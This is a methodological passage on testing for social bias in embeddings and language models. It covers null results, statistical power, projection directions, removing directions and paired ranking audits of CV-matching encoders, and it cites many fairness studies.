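The researchers report very small p-values, but they calculate them as if 160 sentences about 16 professions were independent. If the ten sentences about each profession count as one observation, the AUC has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. Qwen (0.87) and BERT (0.82) pass this threshold, but a model at 0.69 does not. New probes trained on the job sentences reached 1.000. However, the same profession could appear in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could learn which professions were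 on which list. This makes the result weaker evidence of a stereotype than it seems.

In ELMo, a language model from 2018, the gender of a sentence's pronouns and the gender stereotype of a job appear on different components. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, swapped words like *he* and *she* in 400 sentences and ran PCA on the resulting changes in the vectors of job titles. In a plot of selected jobs, the first component separated sentences with male pronouns from those with female pronouns. The second separated jobs like lawyer and developer from jobs like cashier and nurse. The plot shows only a few jobs, but it suggests that a researcher who kept only the first component would have missed the stereotype.

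### Biases outside the first component

A dominant direction can miss a bias completely even when every item has it. In this invented example, the first number in each vector reflects age, and the second reflects how strongly the encoder associates a group with competence.

| Group | Vector | Score on the first component | Score on the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| young men | (10, 1) | 10 | 1 |
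| young women | (10, −1) | 10 | −1 |
| old men | (−10, 1) | −10 | 1 |
| old women | (−10, −1) | −10 | −1 |

The variance is 100 along the first component and 1 along the second, so the first explains 99% of the total. Men and women both average 0 on the first component, which looks like a null result for gender even though both groups of men score higher than both groups of women on the second. If a search system ranked the groups by their dot product with a query at (0, 1), it would put all the men first.

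Real data can behave like this too. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) describes the problem of predicting cloud height above an airport. The height depends on humidity, which is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. These two temperatures rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. In data from Cardiff Airport, the last principal component was roughly this difference. It explained only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

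Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, deliberately produced a false null. They gave a language model film reviews, each followed once by the label "positive" and once by "negative", and ran PCA on the differences between the two vectors. The first component predicted well whether a review was favourable. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the first component instead separated the prompts by the added word, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). The reviews still formed visible groups in a plot of the first three components, so the model had not lost the information.

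*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that adding the same word to both versions of a prompt can change how the two versions differ, so the word's effect may not cancel out in the difference. In a bias test, an unusual word in some job titles could have the same effect.

The importance of the later components varies between models. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) reports that the first two gender components in BERT contain largely the same information, and gives this as a reason to use mainly the first. But *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) found that in three sets of older word embeddings, the first component explained about 48% of the variance in the differences between word pairs like *he* and *she*. Removing it reduced the projections of neutral words onto the gender direction to almost zero, but association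 tests still found bias. The drop in projections is partly true by definition, since removing a direction removes all projections onto it. The association test results show that a projection score can be zero while bias remains elsewhere in the vectors.

A researcher can look for a bias that the dominant direction misses by also testing the later components, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra tests. If labels are available, the difference of group means is a better check. If it separates the groups on held-out items and the dominant direction doesn't, the null result applies only to the dominant direction.

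### How to report a null

A report of a null result should include the effect size, its 95% interval and the smallest effect that the test would have detected with 80% power. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in essays that students write with the help of a language model, gives all but the interval. With a neutral model, the gender difference was 0.22 standard deviations and not significant. With only 20 or 21 essays per gender, the smallest detectable difference was 0.875 standard deviations, so the study attributes the null result to low power rather than an absence of bias.

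This goes slightly too far, because low power is not evidence of bias either. The 95% interval, which follows from the sample sizes, runs from about −0.39 to 0.83, so the data are compatible with no difference, a large difference, or a small one in the other direction. The study would have needed about 63 essays per gender to detect a medium difference of 0.5.

The next table applies the same reasoning to a correlation of 0.10 between countries' job scores and GDP.

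| Number of independent countries | 95% interval | Smallest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.36 to 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 42 | −0.21 to 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 100 | −0.10 to 0.29 | 0.28 |

The first row accounts for similarities between neighbouring countries. Adding templates would make each country's score more precise but would not increase the sample size, which is the number of countries.

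No sample can show that a bias is exactly zero. In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) prove that the sample needed to detect a gap in error rates grows without limit as the gap shrinks. One face recognition system recognised 81.56% of Asian women and 94.44% of Asian men, a gap that requires a sample of 101 to detect. It recognised 96.00% of Indian women and 96.11% of Indian men, and detecting that gap would require a sample of 536,364.

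Researchers therefore have to decide in advance the smallest bias that would matter. If the whole confidence interval lies closer to zero than that, they can rule out a bias of that size along the direction they tested. Otherwise the null result is inconclusive. Existing datasets are often too small to settle the question. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) considers a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5% more accurate when the sentence fits a gender stereotype. Showing with 95% confidence that this system is biased would take a dataset 3.8 times as large as WinoBias, the largest one available at the time.

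Intervals are useful for positive results too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists 52 biases that its method detected in language models, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. The intervals for 17 of them include zero.

Before interpreting a null result, the researcher should also check that the scale works on the new kind of prompt. For the job scale, the researcher could write sentences that state the link outright, such as "People from [COUNTRY] usually work as surgeons" and "People from [COUNTRY] usually work as janitors". If the job direction can't separate even these, it probably can't detect a subtler association. If it can separate them, the researcher might report: "Across 42 countries, job scores correlated with GDP at 0.10 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.39). The test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.42, or 0.59 if similarity between neighbouring countries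 reduces the effective sample size to 20. We tested only the first component, so these figures don't rule out a link along other directions."

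## Checking the score against what systems do

Whether a projection score predicts unequal treatment depends on the system that uses the vectors. If the system only ranks CVs by their similarity to a job advert, the link between the score and unequal treatment follows from how similarity is calculated.

### From a projection to a ranking

Suppose a search tool scores each CV by the dot product of its embedding with q, the embedding of a job advert, and all embeddings have length 1. One CV exists in two versions that differ only in the stated nationality, Norwegian or Moldovan. Let d be the Norwegian version's vector minus the Moldovan version's. The Norwegian version then leads by q·d. For any unit vector m, such as the job-prestige direction, this lead has two parts:

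q·d = (q·m)(m·d) + r·d

Here m·d is the difference between the two versions' projection scores, q·m is the advert's position along the prestige direction, and r is what remains of q after subtracting its component along m. If q·m is 0.10, m·d is 0.12 and the lead is 0.03, the prestige direction contributes 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 and everything else contributes 0.018.

If an advert has no component along m, the first term is zero, so two countries can lie far apart on the scale without any effect on the ranking. The ranking can also favour Norwegians when the projection scores are equal. Many systems instead feed the embeddings into a trained network, which may amplify a direction or ignore it. For these systems, only an experiment can establish a link between the projection scores and the output.

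### Association tests and biased applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran hundreds of such experiments on word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, and made them more or less biased either by removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. For each set of embeddings, they measured the bias with WEAT, trained a system on the embeddings, and measured how much worse the system worked for one group than for another.

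One system worked out whom a pronoun refers to, a task called coreference resolution. The others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. If WEAT predicted their behaviour, every combination of algorithm, task and language should have shown a positive correlation. For coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText. For one measure of bias in English hate speech detection, it was positive when the researchers had moved the word vectors and negative when they had changed the training text. The Spanish results showed no consistent link either. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should test applications directly.

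Part of the problem was that the two measurements often concerned different biases. For example, one of the WEAT tests compares maths with the arts, while the coreference test is about jobs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the analysis with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from the applications' data. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and application bias.

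| Words used for WEAT | Coreference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the application's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

So the original null result for coreference was mostly due to the word lists, but the one for hate speech was not. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, whereas the coreference test depends directly on which job goes with which pronoun. The high correlations come from embeddings whose bias the researchers deliberately varied using an expanded version of the same word lists, so embeddings that differ in ordinary ways might show a weaker link. A coreference system built on an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still scored about 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on stereotyped sentences.

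Studies of language models have also found inconsistent links between internal bias measures and biased behaviour. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated a test in which a measure of internal gender bias had correlated strongly with biased behaviour. When the internal measure came from a different dataset, the correlation fell to about 0.16. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found strong correlations for some internal measures and weaker ones for others, but it compared only five models, so a correlation had to exceed 0.88 to be significant. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures before and after adapting models to a task and found that biases can carry over. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) still describes the evidence as mixed.

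A score is thus more likely to predict a system's behaviour if both concern the same association. Libovický's job direction might help predict how a job-matching tool behaves, but there is little reason to expect it to predict errors in a hate speech filter.

### Strong associations, similar decisions

Even when the subject matches, a system may not use an association. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. Given only a surname, eight language models distributed 100 points across levels of university prestige and types of school. All eight assigned more points to high-status options for elite surnames than for common ones, by 6 to 62 points, though the smallest difference was not significant.

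The models then scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared under different surnames with the same qualifications. The effect of an elite surname was demonstrably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations in five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the 62-point difference. The results for the other three models were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for elite names.

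Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, but this is nearly uninformative because the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The correlation across 80 combinations of model and surname pair was 0.07, which is better evidence, although the combinations are not independent. Neither correlation was likely to be high, because the decisions hardly differed. The near-zero effects in the models with the strongest associations are more convincing evidence than either correlation.

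These models had four relevant pieces of evidence about each applicant and could disregard the name. A ranking by dot product can't disregard the name, because every part of a CV's vector that overlaps with the advert's vector affects the score. The result shows that biased associations don't always lead to biased treatment, but it doesn't suggest that encoders are equally safe.

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandfather and a grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the text states that the grandson is struggling. The researchers added either the correct answer or the stereotyped one (here, "the grandfather") and trained a linear probe on each layer to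 tell the two versions apart.

The probes worked best in the middle layers. To find out where the information affected the answer, the researchers estimated how much the model's choice would change if they replaced each layer's vectors with those from a different version of the question. The estimated change was largest in the last layer. The distance between that layer and the one where the probes worked best was 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

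Some distance between the peaks is to be expected, since the last layer produces the answer directly. The stereotyped answer was always the wrong one, so the probes may also have learned to recognise answers that contradict the text. But the researchers also switched off individual features, which are directions that a separate network had extracted from the models' vectors. Switching off some of these reduced the measured bias, while switching off others increased it. A feature's association with a stereotype was therefore not enough to predict its effect on the output.

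### What remains after removing a direction

Another way to test a direction is to remove it and see whether the bias disappears. The formula is

x′ = x − (x·m)m

The new vector x′ always has a projection of zero, because m·x′ = m·x − (x·m)(m·m) and m·m is 1. For example, let m = (1, 0) be a gender direction, with the following invented vectors:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
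| receptionist | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| mechanic | (−2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| carpenter | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) |

All four words now score zero on the gender scale, but the two stereotypically female jobs are still close to each other and far from the two stereotypically male ones. A classifier could separate the two pairs perfectly using the second number.

Real embeddings behave much the same way. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that greatly reduce gender bias in word embeddings, as each method defines it, but they could still recover gender from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore left bias removal out of their experiments, expecting it to lower WEAT scores without changing how an application behaves.

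In the word embeddings that Kresin and colleagues studied, the first five gender components explained nearly 80% of the variance between word pairs and the first ten over 93%, but removing more of them sometimes lowered the WEAT score and sometimes raised it. Words also increasingly lost their original nearest neighbours, which made the embeddings less useful. The paper also reports that the vectors moved further from their original positions with each removal, but this is unavoidable because removing k components moves a vector by the square root of the sum of its k squared projections, which can't shrink as k grows.

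Deleting gendered words from the text has similar limits. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic CVs with short biographies. Classifiers given the embedded biographies and some other CV data identified the applicant's gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered accuracy only to between 74.5% and 80.2% across nine embedding models, compared with 50% for guessing.

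Suppose, on the other hand, that the bias does shrink after removal. That doesn't prove that the direction carried the bias its name suggests. In the CV example, the lead after removal is q·d − (q·m)(m·d), before any rescaling of the vectors. It falls whenever q and d both have a component of the same sign along m, whatever m represents. With an advert at q = (0.6, 0.8) and a difference between nationalities of d = (0.2, 0.1), the results would be:

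| Direction removed | Lead of the favoured nationality |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| (1, 0), named "prestige" | 0.08 |
| (0, 1), named "pleasantness" | 0.12 |
| (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of the two | −0.01 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the advert itself | 0.00 |

A researcher who tried only the first removal might report that prestige caused 60% of the bias. But removing the mixture reduces the bias more than removing either named direction, and removing the advert's own direction always eliminates it, because every CV then scores zero. A causal claim therefore also requires that the ranking remain useful after the removal and that the reduction be larger than for other plausible directions. Overlap between directions makes the second condition hard to meet.

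### Editing race and gender in language models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence that directions can matter for decisions. Karvonen and Marks gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender and asked whether to invite the applicant to an interview. With short prompts that included a warning against discrimination, the models showed almost no bias. When they added realistic details to the prompts, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For example, the racial gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11.

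The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. This is the opposite of what one might expect from well-known association tests, in which African American names lie closer to unpleasant words. Karvonen and Marks did not run association tests on their models, but the result suggests that stereotypes are not a reliable guide to the direction of unequal treatment.

They then edited four open models. To find the race direction, they computed the difference of group means from the models' internal vectors for prompts with applicants labelled as Black or White. They also divided each entry of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a unit vector u. They found the gender direction in the same way. While the model read a CV, they changed each vector v at every layer to

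v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. If the groups average 3 and −1, b is 1, and every vector ends up with a projection of 1. Plain removal would set it to 0, which may be far from anything the model normally processes. In early trials, plain removal left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

After editing, the gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, and in settings without bias their average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The directions came from simple synthetic prompts but also worked on real CVs. They reduced bias even when the only sign of race was membership in an alumni group of a historically Black university.

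This is strong evidence that those directions influenced those decisions, but it doesn't validate a direction that PCA finds in a sentence encoder. Karvonen and Marks used group labels, so they knew what their directions were meant to separate, and they confirmed the effect by measuring interview decisions. They also edited every layer of a text-generating model, while an encoder test usually examines only the final vector.

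A system can lose a race direction without much harm, because that direction separates applicants by race, which should be irrelevant to the decision. But Libovický's job direction separates surgeons from janitors, and a job-matching tool needs that information. To keep nationality from affecting the ranking, one would try to neutralise the differences between nationalities, not between jobs.

### Tests of encoders used for jobs

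Some studies have tested encoders on the task itself. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) searched the same long list of job titles twice, once with the masculine form of a title and once with the feminine form. They tested 60 to 99 such pairs in each of four languages. A gender-neutral encoder would have ranked the list in the same order both times.

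They compared the two orders using rank-biased overlap. At each depth, it takes the share of titles that the tops of both lists have in common, then averages these shares over all depths. Identical lists score 1. The table shows the results for a list of masculine titles, together with each encoder's search quality, averaged over the languages (higher is better).

| Encoder | German | Spanish | French | Portuguese | Search quality |
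|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5, base | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Multilingual E5, large | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Multilingual USE | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Multilingual USE, large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

The paper gives 0.5 as the lowest possible score for two orders of the same list. By its formula, however, a random order would score 0.5 on average, and reversing a long list gives about 0.31. The formula also weights all depths equally. With around two thousand titles, the overlaps at the first 20 depths make up only about 1% of the average, so these scores barely reflect the results a user would see.

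The Spanish words for lawyer, *abogado* and *abogada*, had the lowest overlap of all the Spanish pairs in the base version of E5. Among the top 20 results, words for associate, assistant or intern appeared in two titles for the masculine form and eight for the feminine form. Grammar may partly explain this, since *ayudante* and *asistente* (both "assistant") have the same form for men and women and so don't clash with a feminine query. A woman who entered her own job title would still have seen more junior positions.

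In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) audited six encoders for use in hiring but did not test any rankings. Using 99,000 biographies from 28 professions, Yadav calculated the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each profession and treated a lower value as more bias. The base version of E5 scored 0.776. A version trained further to tell relevant from irrelevant documents scored 0.764, not a significant difference, while a version trained by distillation scored 0.599.

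An early analysis treated every pair of biographies as an independent observation, with up to 290 million pairs for one profession, and gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of only 0.0046. Yadav corrected this by comparing the encoders across the 28 professions, and the drop for the distilled version remained highly significant.

But the measure is doubtful, because a low cosine between men's and women's biographies may have nothing to do with gender. If any two biographies from the same profession had an average cosine of 0.78 in one encoder and 0.60 in another, regardless of gender, neither encoder would separate men from women, yet the second would count as more biased because its cosine is lower. Comparing the cosine between men and women with the cosines among men and among women would solve this. When Yadav centred the embeddings or removed their top components, the difference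 between the distilled version and the original became unstable and sometimes reversed.

A second test measured whether sentences lay closer to stereotyped than to counter-stereotyped completions. For professions, the preference for stereotyped completions was 0.0129 in the distilled version and 0.0018 in the original. The preference in the distilled version is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 24 tests in the audit. This gives some support to the claim that this kind of training increases bias, although the distillation here did not shrink the model, while the distillation that produced Distilled mUSE did. A cosine difference of 0.01 is not enough to tell whether any applicant's position in a ranking would change.

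Audits that do measure rankings have reached different conclusions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that White-associated names did better in 85% of comparisons in résumé searches based on embeddings, as cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026). Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) found only small effects in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They used language models to help write 100 neutral CVs for five jobs, produced nine versions of each with different signs of gender, origin, age, residence, language or disability, and ranked them with a fine-tuned sentence encoder. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set, but two other measures gave borderline results, one of them even for the neutral CVs.

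Their design could hide a bias in the rankings, because they ranked each version of a CV only against CVs with the same demographic details. If the encoder lowered the score of every CV with a North African name by the same amount, the order within that group would not change. A language model also rewrote each CV as a list of skills, education and similar fields before it was encoded, which may have removed many of the demographic signs.

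### A paired ranking test

To avoid the first problem, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) changed one CV at a time and kept the other applicants the same. It tested two language models and two decision models, which output probabilities for fixed answers, but the design suits an encoder just as well.

In this invented example, five people submit CVs for a job. Adding "Nationality: Norwegian" to a CV lowers its similarity to the advert by 0.01, and adding "Nationality: Moldovan" lowers it by 0.04.

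| CV | Original score | Original rank | Rank as Norwegian | Rank as Moldovan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.68 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.66 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.63 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.60 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On average, the Moldovan version ranks 0.8 places lower than the Norwegian one. If the employer interviews the top three, three of the five applicants get an interview as Norwegians but only two do as Moldovans. The Moldovan interview rate is 67% of the Norwegian rate, below the 80% that US regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. If all five applicants had been changed to Moldovan at once, every score would have fallen by 0.04 and the ranking would have stayed the same.

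A full test could look like this:

1. Collect 60 CVs for one job advert and remove names, birthplaces, native languages and other signs of origin.
2. Add the line "Nationality: [COUNTRY]" in the same place, using each of the 42 countries in turn. As a control, make versions with a harmless line of similar length, such as "Driving licence: category B".
3. Put one changed CV at a time into the pool, leave the other 59 as they were, and record its new score and rank.
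4. Average the rank shifts for each country over the 60 CVs, counting upward moves as positive, and subtract the average for all countries.
5. Correlate the 42 results with the countries' projection scores, which should come from separate prompts and have their sign fixed in advance.

The fourth step matters because adding any line can change a CV's rank. In one decision model that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, European names moved CVs down by 0.29 places on average, in pools of 41 to 65. North American names moved them down by 0.17 places, so the two groups differed by only 0.12 places.

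The control versions show how much the ranking changes for reasons unrelated to nationality. Ul Haq and colleagues estimated this by scoring unchanged CVs seven times. With GPT-6 Luna, an average of 30% of the applicants in the usual top five dropped out of it in each run, about as many as after a demographic change. An encoder normally gives the same result every time, so harmless edits must replace repeated runs.

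The test has 2,520 rankings but covers only 42 countries, so it would probably miss a weak correlation between the scores and the rank shifts. A clear positive correlation would show that the projection score predicts how the encoder treats nationalities for this job. If the rank shifts are large but don't correlate with the scores, the encoder treats nationalities differently in a way the scale doesn't capture. If the shifts are no larger than for the control line, the ranking shows no sign of nationality bias for this advert, even if the countries are far apart on the scale.

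A correlation could also arise because the encoder places CVs from richer countries closer to any advert. A second advert, for a low-prestige job, can test this. In the earlier example, the Norwegian CV led by 0.030 for an advert with q·m = 0.10, and 0.012 of this came from the prestige direction. If a cleaning job's advert has q·m = −0.05, that part becomes −0.05 × 0.12 = −0.006. The lead should then fall to about 0.012, if the other 0.018 stays the same and the nationality line changes the cleaners' CVs in the same way. If the lead stays near 0.030 over several such pairs of adverts, it has some cause other than the prestige of the job.
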